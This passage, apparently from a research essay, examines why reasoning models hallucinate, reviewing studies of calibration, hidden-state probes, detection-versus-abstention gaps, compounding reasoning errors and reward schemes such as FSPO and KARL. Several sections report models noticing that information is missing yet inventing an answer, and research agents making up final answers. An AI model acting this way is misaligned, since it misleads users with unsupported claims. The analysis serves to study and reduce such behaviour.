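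If reasoning helps models recall facts, gaps in knowledge are a poor explanation for why reasoning models might hallucinate more. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses on 60% of those 40, making 24 errors if every guess is wrong. If reasoning helps it recall 10 of the missing answers, the same guess rate produces 18 errors. To make more errors than before, the model would have to guess on more than 80% of the remaining 30 questions.

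## Can models tell what they do not know?

Whether a model guesses on questions it can't answer depends partly on whether it can recognise them. Its internal calculations have to differ between the questions it will get right and the ones it will get wrong. The model may also be able to report this difference accurately, for example by saying it is 60% sure. To avoid guessing, it has to abstain when its chance of being right is low. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might have a good internal signal but still claim to be certain of everything, or say it is unsure and then answer anyway.

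### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

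Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 50 questions, 0.6 on each of 30 and 0.2 on each of the other 20. The table shows the expected results if it answers only when its confidence is above a threshold.

| What the model can see | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance on each question | None | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Its chance on each question | 0.5 | 63 | 17 | 20 |
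| Its chance on each question | 0.75 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Only its average chance, 0.67 | 0.5 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Only its average chance, 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A model that assigns its average chance of being right, 67%, to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It answers every question at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. With a penalty of 3 points per error, which corresponds to the 0.75 threshold, the model that uses each question's chance scores 45 − 15 = 30 points. The model that uses only the average can do no better than zero, by never answering. Incentives can make a model more cautious, but they can remove errors selectively only if the model has some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

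Even the model whose confidence exactly matches its chance of answering each question correctly has an AUROC of only 0.81, because it will miss a few easy questions and get a few hard ones right. An AUROC well below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model's confidence is inaccurate.

A model can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example if it is 99% confident in every right answer and 98% confident in every wrong one. Rescaling its confidence would fix the calibration, but no rescaling could separate right answers from wrong ones for a model that is 67% confident in everything.

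### Early evidence of self-knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the largest models were well calibrated. For open-ended questions, the researchers showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. The probability the model gave to "true" helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

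They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before seeing any answer. Models trained to do this on trivia could still partly distinguish questions they would get right from ones they would get wrong in mathematics, code and story completion, but their predictions there were poorly calibrated. To test whether the models were just recognising hard questions, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

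GPT-4 lost calibration during reinforcement learning, but it may have kept its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because the histograms that Kalai and colleagues reprint show only calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models also looked miscalibrated after preference training, and that a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of the problem. This adjustment makes all the probabilities less extreme but largely preserves their order, so training seems to have distorted the scale of those models' confidence more than the ranking.

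### The known-name circuit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions. The researchers found a circuit, or group of connected internal features, that is on by default and makes the model say it lacks the information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for a known entity, which switch this circuit off, and the model answers. The circuit stays on when the question is about an unknown person called Michael Batkin, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

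The same thing can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognising a name is a crude guide to whether the model knows a particular fact, since it may have been trained on a lot of text about a politician without learning their birthday. These hallucinations come from poor self-knowledge. A stronger tendency to abstain might prevent some of them, but it could also suppress correct answers about familiar people. The circuit might also help explain why some larger models did worse on the invented terms in *PhantomBench*, because parts of those terms could seem familiar.

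Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Probes of reasoning models

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, probed two reasoning models between the end of their reasoning and the start of their answer. They trained the probes on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the answer would be right, then compared the probes' predictions with the confidence the models stated. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, with calibration errors in percentage points.

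| Questions | Right answers | Error of stated confidence | Error of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 52.9 | 1.4 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 43.6 | 7.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 66.1 | 7.5 |

On EntityQuestions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 and the probe had 0.91. The model was therefore fairly good at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, even though its stated confidence was far too high.

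The signal is weaker for obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the other model, Ministral-3-8B, had an AUROC of 0.53 for stated confidence and 0.63 for the probe. Qwen's low calibration error on that test is little evidence that its probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a probe that assigned every answer a 6.6% chance of being right would have almost no calibration error. Weak discrimination may also help explain why the model that He and colleagues trained to follow confidence targets still scored below zero on SimpleQA Verified.

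The probes were much better at predicting which questions a model could answer than at identifying which of several answers to the same question was right, where the AUROC was only about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. This weakness matters less for abstention than for choosing among answers, because abstention mainly requires predicting whether the model can answer the question.

Other studies suggest that probes partly detect how hard a question is. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), after a model had written only eight tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, a probe could predict whether the model would succeed. A baseline that used the length of the text and the model's uncertainty about the next token scored 0.59, and the probe scored more than 0.21 higher. But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports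 that early hidden states add little to predictions across questions once the baseline includes question difficulty.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier using only features of the text reached 0.78. This makes the probes weaker evidence that a model has private access to what it knows, though a model could still sensibly abstain because a question looks hard.

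The signal is also ambiguous for many questions. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, plotted the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and similar models for questions the models had answered correctly or incorrectly. The two groups separated clearly at the extremes but overlapped in the middle. Some of the overlap may come from lucky guesses, which make an unknown fact look known.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured Llama-3-8B's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. More confident answers were more often right, but the calibration error was about 32 points, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 80%. The model also abstained on some questions it usually got right when it did answer.

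### Do models use their confidence?

A probe can find information in a model that has no effect on its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects abstention. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and measured four models' confidence in their answers. They then asked the questions again with an added option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round strongly predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternatives they considered.

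To test for causation, the researchers changed the hidden states of one model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained less when they boosted the pattern associated with high confidence and more when they suppressed that pattern. At least some models can therefore use their confidence to decide when to abstain. But the researchers had strongly encouraged caution by telling the models in the prompt that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Even with that prompt, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and they left it out of the analysis.

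### The detection-to-abstention gap

Without such encouragement, reasoning models often notice a problem with a question and answer it anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models questions that lacked information needed to answer them. The questions came from a set of mostly mathematical problems with missing premises and from four parts of AbstentionBench, a benchmark covering subjects such as history, science and medical diagnosis. A language model checked whether each chain of reasoning mentioned the missing information.

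The researchers also tried telling models to check for missing information before solving, and using reinforcement learning to reward abstention on the unanswerable questions. The table divides the replies to unanswerable questions into three groups. It counts every abstention as a result of noticing the problem, which was true of all 200 abstentions the researchers checked by hand.

| Model | Condition | Noticed and abstained | Noticed but answered | Did not notice |
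|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Unchanged | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Instruction | 52.7% | 3.8% | 43.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Unchanged | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Instruction | 65.8% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 5.8% | 30.6% |

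When the unchanged models noticed that information was missing, they still answered about 60% of the time. Those answers made up a third of R1-Distill's unsupported answers and two-fifths of Qwen's. In the rest, the reasoning never mentioned the gap, so failure to notice it was the larger source of error.

The instruction also made both models notice missing information more often, with Qwen's rate rising from 53% to 73%. So the models sometimes fail to notice it only because they don't check. Training mostly on solvable problems does little to teach a model to check.

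After Gu and colleagues trained R1-Distill and Qwen to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they detected a problem. But Qwen still failed to detect 27% of the unanswerable questions, and accuracy on solvable questions fell by 5 percentage points for R1-Distill and 4 for Qwen.

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) offers stronger evidence that a model can have a good signal that a question is unanswerable and not act on it. One of its problems asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives only the rate after the sixteenth minute, not the rate before it. Qwen3-4B recognised in its reasoning that something was missing in nearly four-fifths of unanswerable questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those.

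The researchers then trained the model on the payphone problem alone. They made a copy of it and told the copy to answer answerable questions and abstain on the rest. Over ten small updates, the original learned to match the copy's word probabilities without being given the instruction. Its share of unsupported answers after recognising a problem fell from 42.7% to 4.5%, and correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%.

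A probe for unanswerable questions performed almost identically before and after training, with an average AUROC of 0.957 before and 0.955 after. The training therefore changed how the model used the signal but barely changed the signal. Abstention didn't improve when the researchers put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version instead.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how the internal components of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters affect whether they answer or abstain. They measured how strongly each model preferred the most likely first word of an answer over the most likely first word of an abstention. Components in the earlier layers tended to push towards answering, while later ones pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. The models leaned towards answering on 27%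 of the unanswerable questions.

Only part of that 27% is a failure to use the signal. The preference had an average AUROC of 0.81 for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so making the models uniformly more cautious would also have made them refuse more answerable questions. But a small classifier that used the individual components made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the models, with fewer unnecessary abstentions. The components therefore contained useful information that was lost by the time the model chose its first word.

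All these tests of unused signals use questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Not knowing a singer's birthday is different, because nothing in the question shows that the model lacks the answer. Li and Gu note that their method would not be enough for subtle factual hallucinations where the model detects no uncertainty. The probe results on SimpleQA Verified suggest that such cases may be common among obscure facts.

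### Does an unused signal support the incentive account?

The grading-incentive account predicts this behavior. Under a binary reward, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so a model gains nothing by abstaining when it is unsure. A short instruction can also restore much of the missing abstention, just as a note about scoring removed almost all of GPT-5-mini's abstentions. This suggests that many models have a usable signal of their own uncertainty but too low a threshold for answering. TruthRL's results also fit this account, since changing the reward made its models abstain selectively.

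But other kinds of training could also produce a low threshold. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B learned to reason purely by imitation, yet its gap was about as large as Qwen's.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave eleven models mathematics and code prompts with no valid answer, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°. A single pattern in the hidden states separated these from valid prompts with an average AUROC of 0.94, but it had almost no overlap with the pattern that makes models refuse harmful requests. In six pairs of models, the version before instruction tuning already had a similar mismatch.

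The mismatch was already there after pretraining, so a binary reward in later training can't have created it. The reward may instead have given models no reason to connect the signal to abstention. If so, a better reward could remove many more errors than the binary reward had added. The evidence is limited, though, because models may abstain through a different mechanism from the one they use to refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu found that the pattern for impossible questions overlapped more with one linked to pointing out that a question is invalid than with the one for refusing harmful requests.

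### Does reasoning training weaken the signal?

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a finding from AbstentionBench that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two pairs of models. After this training, the models could have been worse at detecting what they do not know, more likely to answer despite signs of uncertainty, or both.

Reasoning training doesn't always destroy the signal, since probes still found it in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B. But these studies didn't probe the same models before that training, so the signal may once have been stronger. Yao and colleagues, who measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, found mixed calibration results.

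That measure could get worse even if the internal signal stayed the same. Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's replies on fewer answers. If the model then gives the same answer ten times out of ten whether or not it has learned the fact, agreement between answers no longer indicates uncertainty, but a probe might still detect that uncertainty.

Longer reasoning can also give a model more chances to answer a question after correctly flagging that it may be unanswerable. Before the payphone training, Qwen3-4B's responses to unanswerable questions averaged about 4,500 tokens. The model often identified the missing information early, then invented an assumption to replace it and kept calculating.

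## Do errors build up over long chains of reasoning?

If each step in a chain of reasoning is right 99% of the time, and the model never repairs a mistake, the chance that all 100 steps in a chain are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is under 1%. On this view, reasoning models hallucinate because long chains give them more chances to go wrong.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula as a first approximation. The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to be right, whatever came before, and that a single error ruins the task. The paper also shows that a small improvement in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

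### What repair changes

Reasoning models often go back over their work and correct it. Suppose that at each step a sound chain has a 0.02 chance of going wrong, and a faulty chain has a 0.10 chance of recovering. The share of faulty chains grows until as many recover as go wrong:

- long-run share of faulty chains = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 17%

The table shows the share of faulty chains after different numbers of steps, with the same 0.02 chance of going wrong in each column.

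| Steps | No repair | 0.01 chance of repair | 0.10 chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 52% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 17% |

If a reasoning model often corrects its errors, chains of 50 and 100 steps are equally reliable. If it rarely does, added length reduces reliability almost as much as in the simple model. How well compounding errors explain hallucination therefore depends on how often models correct themselves.

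### Observed errors and planted errors

In two studies, chains of reasoning that contained an error usually ended in a wrong answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first step of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was usually wrong too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models reached the right answer in 23% of the chains with a detected failure on one set of visual puzzles, and in 46% on a test of visual mathematics.

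These figures don't show that the early error caused the wrong answer, because a question that is too hard for the model would produce both. Gekhman and colleagues found that chains containing a wrong fact end in fewer right answers, and Yu and colleagues make this point about that finding. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9% for steps that followed an error and 3.1% for steps that followed a correct one. This difference could also have two explanations, since errors may cause more errors or may cluster in the hard parts of a problem.

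Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error and comparing the same chain with and without it. Models recover far more often in these experiments. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took problems that all nine of their reasoning models had solved, cut each chain at one of five points and inserted something harmful, such as a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The model then continued the chain eight times. In most cases, the majority of these continuations still reached the right answer on nearly all the problems. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in one chain.

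Recovery depends mostly on the model that continues the chain. QwQ-32B got a majority right on 97% of problems when it continued disrupted chains from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the smaller model did so on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's chains.

Models often responded to a planted error by expressing doubt, for example with "wait". Rewriting the reasoning in a more assertive style, without changing its content, removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy more consistently than planting errors did. Training that discourages expressions of doubt could therefore make models less likely to correct their errors.

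Models probably recover from their own mistakes less often than these rates suggest. The models could already solve the test problems, and another model wrote the errors, whereas a model's own mistakes are steps it found plausible. Some of the planted errors may also have been correct steps. In one published example, the problem is to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step restates this correctly.

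The repair model also predicts that early errors should do less harm, because they leave more time for correction. Von Recum and colleagues found that early errors did more harm. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) also found this pattern. R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered from 65.5% of distractions inserted at the start of its reasoning and 93% of those inserted four-fifths of the way through, possibly because a model interrupted late already has most of a correct solution to return to. But *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that inserted numerical errors cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 60% whether they came at the second, third or fourth step. Most of those solutions had only two to five steps, which left little room for repair.

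### Errors in earlier turns

Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a conversation instead of a single chain. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

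The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. More errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 for models that answered without reasoning, and making the models larger didn't fix this. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, so this may be because they work out each turn separately. The result is therefore little evidence about how an error affects the chain of reasoning a model is currently writing.

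In a test of how many additions a model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. To reach that length, GPT-5 must have either made an error in only about 1 in 10,000 steps or corrected most of its errors.

### Do reasoning models make more faulty steps?

The main evidence that faulty steps cause hallucinations comes from *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, and all six reasoning models hallucinated more. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, while the other four had learned by imitating R1's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs, with the counterpart's score first.

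| Reasoning model | Counterpart | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

Some of these scores are suspiciously low. In HaluEval-QA, a model chooses which of two answers is correct, so random guessing should score about 50%, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. Poor reasoning alone is unlikely to produce that result. Perhaps many replies were incomplete or in the wrong format. Reasoning models also didn't always do worse in this paper, as o1 scored higher than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three tests.

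Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, to find the source of R1's errors. The most common cause was a wrong step in the reasoning. The second most common was a final answer that contradicted sound reasoning. In a third group, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one.

This sample can't show what share of all hallucinations come from faulty steps. It leaves out questions that both models got wrong, where most knowledge gaps would appear. Because the test offers two answers to choose from, it also gives little evidence of whether a model would have abstained on an open question. And a wrong step can be a guess at a missing fact, so "faulty step" and "knowledge gap" may describe the same error.

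### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct. Their theory has three parts:

- **Noisy training.** If a model is rarely right, most attempts earn nothing and teach it nothing, while an occasional success causes a large change. Relative to the average update, the noise is √((1 − p) ÷ p), where p is the chance of being right. This is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%.
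- **Forced variety.** To find answers that earn a reward, the model has to keep trying different ones, which increases the risk of producing false statements.
- **Confident errors.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training has no signal with which to correct it.

None of this proves that training makes reasoning less factual. The second part holds only if more variety means more falsehoods. The third part explains why an error might survive, but not what causes it.

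GRPO can encourage faulty steps more directly because it gives every word in an attempt the same advantage. If a chain contains a false statement but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the false statement along with the rest. The model may then repeat that error on a problem where it does affect the answer.

This connects compounding error to incentives, but to a different incentive from the one Kalai and colleagues describe. When the final answer is right, a bad step gets the same reward as a good one. A ternary reward wouldn't change that, because it also depends only on the final answer.

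### A reward for each step

Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO, uses an automated checker to compare each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right. Training also reverses the advantage for individual sentences to discourage false ones in successful attempts and encourage true ones in failed attempts.

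FSPO rewards abstention no more than a wrong answer. If the passages support six of a chain's ten sentences and contradict none, the chain earns 1.6 when its final answer is right and 0.6 when it is wrong or "I don't know".

After FSPO training on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 48% to 83% on HaluEval-QA, from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, and from 65% to 90% on grade-school mathematics. Those gains include the effects of ordinary training, but Li and Ng also trained a version on the same questions with a reward only for the final answer. They report that FSPO did better than this version on both HaluEval-QA and harder mathematics.

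### Known facts that go wrong mid-chain

A step can be wrong even when the model knows the fact it needs, much as models in TrapQA failed to use facts they had stated correctly elsewhere. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,500 problems. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave a wrong answer, a larger model located the faulty step. If the step contained a factual error, the larger model turned it into a separate question, which Qwen then answered without the surrounding reasoning.

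Qwen solved 66.3% of the problems. In 22.8%, it misstated a fact that it got right when asked separately, and in 3.8%, it got the fact wrong both times. In the other 7.1%, it contradicted the context. About two-thirds of its wrong answers therefore involved misstating a fact it apparently knew. A second judge model produced similar figures.

But a second attempt can succeed by chance. If a model gets a fact wrong 30% of the time whatever the context, it will correct 70% of its errors by trying again, and this test would wrongly count all of those corrected errors as caused by the context. Asking each question many times, with and without the surrounding reasoning, would separate the effect of context from chance. The researchers have other evidence that context interferes. Adding irrelevant conditions to grade-school problems lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 94.8% to 81.5%.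 Most of the problems were mathematical, though, so the results may not apply to obscure facts about people.

The team's own remedy rewards steps that agree with the model's other attempts at the same problem, especially the successful ones. After training, the share of answers that misstated known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. The team also retrained models with FSPO and ordinary GRPO on the same data, which helps check Li and Ng's claims.

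| Model and test | Before training | Final answer only | FSPO | Agreement between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, HaluEval | 48.0 | 51.1 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, TruthfulQA | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HaluEval | 65.0 | 69.8 | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, HaluEval | 65.3 | 69.8 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
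| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 35.5 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

Rewarding only the final answer improved every score, the opposite of what we would expect from Li and Ng's theory. Step-level rewards added a little more in most cases, but FSPO did worse than the final-answer reward in three of the six rows. This evidence suggests that scoring the steps removes some errors, but that rewarding only the final answer did not make these models less truthful overall.

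### How far errors spread in research agents

A research agent is a system that plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a report, often over many rounds, so an early mistake has plenty of chances to spread. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined six agents on 100 tasks chosen because they tended to produce hallucinations. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in their sources.

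Very few of the agents' hallucinated claims affected later plans. Among the five agents whose plans were visible, the share of planned actions based on an earlier hallucination ranged from 0.2% for Perplexity to 1.8% for Qwen. This measure covers only plans, so it misses false claims that led directly to other false claims.

The researchers also traced which errors might have led to others. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that appeared to start a chain came in the first third of the run. The researchers describe this as a cascade, but the first of several errors tends to come early even if the errors are unrelated. If two errors fell at random points in a run, the first would be in the opening third 56% of the time. The links are also inferred from completed runs, because nobody removed an early error to see whether the later ones disappeared.

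Compounding errors can't explain every failure here. In runs where the researchers found no earlier hallucination, the commercial agents often made up a final answer, while an open-source agent from Salesforce declined to give one.

### Does longer thinking create errors?

If errors build up with length, making the same model think longer should produce more of them. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested this with 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

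Longer thinking increased the error rate for several models. On SimpleQA, the rate rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for GPT-OSS-20B, with little change in accuracy. But 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's new errors were on questions where it had abstained at low effort, and only 5% replaced a right answer. We would expect that share to be much higher if long chains were corrupting knowledge that the model could otherwise use. Even on FRAMES, whose questions require several steps, over 85% of the new errors had been abstentions.

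Two other models made fewer errors when they thought for longer. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's error rate on SimpleQA fell by 12 points, and 89% of the errors it avoided became abstentions. For Grok-3 mini, 93% did. Longer thinking thus mainly changed how often these models answered, with some answering more and others less. This difference may be why more room to reason did not increase hallucination in *PhantomBench*.

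Zhao and colleagues also prove that thinking can't supply information about an arbitrary fact the model never learned. Thinking can still help a model recall a fact or use a search tool. With search, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of difficult research questions from 41% to 53% and cut its error rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by over 10 points. A long chain is therefore not harmful in itself, and the extra errors appeared when the model couldn't look up new information.

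Errors that build on each other may still be part of why a model answers instead of abstaining. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B was asked when a researcher had received an award. At low effort, it explored a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it first suggested "maybe in 2005", then invented details that each made the guess seem better supported, and became "fairly sure", although the date was wrong.

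Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias and note that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so 17% of one is roughly three times as many words as 46% of a low-effort chain. At high effort, the model had therefore usually searched for longer before the wrong answer appeared, and it then had far more reasoning left in which to justify that answer.

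## Would changing the rewards alone bring abstention back?

Under a ternary reward, a model that is unsure enough scores best by abstaining. But training can only strengthen or weaken replies the model produces, a few at a time, so it may not lead to the behaviour that scores best. Some models never start to abstain, and others stop answering altogether.

### When there are no abstentions to reward

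Suppose training samples eight attempts at each question from a model that abstains once in every 1,000 attempts. Over 99% of these groups of eight contain no abstention for a ternary reward to reinforce. When an abstention does appear among seven wrong answers, it gets a large advantage of about 2.6, so the reward can make abstention more common as long as the model still sometimes abstains.

Gao and colleagues observed this in a test of KARL, their two-stage training method. The second stage rewards abstention on questions that the model keeps getting wrong. When the first stage used only a binary reward, Llama-3.1-8B stopped abstaining, and the second stage never brought abstention back. The final model answered 55.5% of NaturalQuestions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly. When only half of the first-stage questions used the binary reward, the model still abstained on 18% of questions after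 the first stage and on 41% after the second.

A developer who adds a ternary reward after long binary training could therefore be too late, unless something else produces the first abstentions. TruthRL's prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, which may be one reason its ternary reward worked. Supervised examples are another option. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a short round of fine-tuning that teaches the model to judge its own reasoning before it answers or abstains. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate judgments, correct answers and appropriate abstentions.

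### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues also trained Llama on NaturalQuestions with the usual ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose steeply in the first training steps, and correct answers became less common. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the model soon abstained on every question, which made every advantage zero and stopped the learning.

They call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the first groups of attempts used in training. Most of the groups that affected abstention contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. The ternary reward always favours abstention in such groups, so the early updates mostly teach the model to abstain, including on questions it might have learned to answer.

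In KARL, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one attempt in the group is right, and +1 if none is. The binary reward on half of the first-stage questions slows the model's rapid shift toward abstaining, because it provides no training signal when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows results on NaturalQuestions, with right answers minus wrong answers in the last column.

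| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (starting model) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (starting model) | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 |
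| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL kept more correct answers than the ternary reward for both models, but also more errors. The reliability score Gao and colleagues use ranks KARL first for both. On the net score, which counts answers the same way the ternary reward does, KARL does slightly better than the ternary reward for Llama and worse for Qwen.

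The extra errors are not surprising, because KARL treats a question as one the model can answer after a single lucky attempt. REIN uses a similar rule with 16 attempts. If a model always answers and is right one time in ten, at least one of 16 attempts will be right 81% of the time. The reward then usually discourages abstention on a question the model gets wrong nine times out of ten.

### How a penalty can silence a model

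Larger penalties bring a further danger, which Che and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They study a rule that gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, which Kalai and colleagues also discuss, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ).

In their analysis, the model's probability of answering, P, depends on a number v that training adjusts. A higher v means that the model answers more often. If the chance of being right is q, and each question has its own v, training changes v in proportion to:

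- P × (1 − P) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

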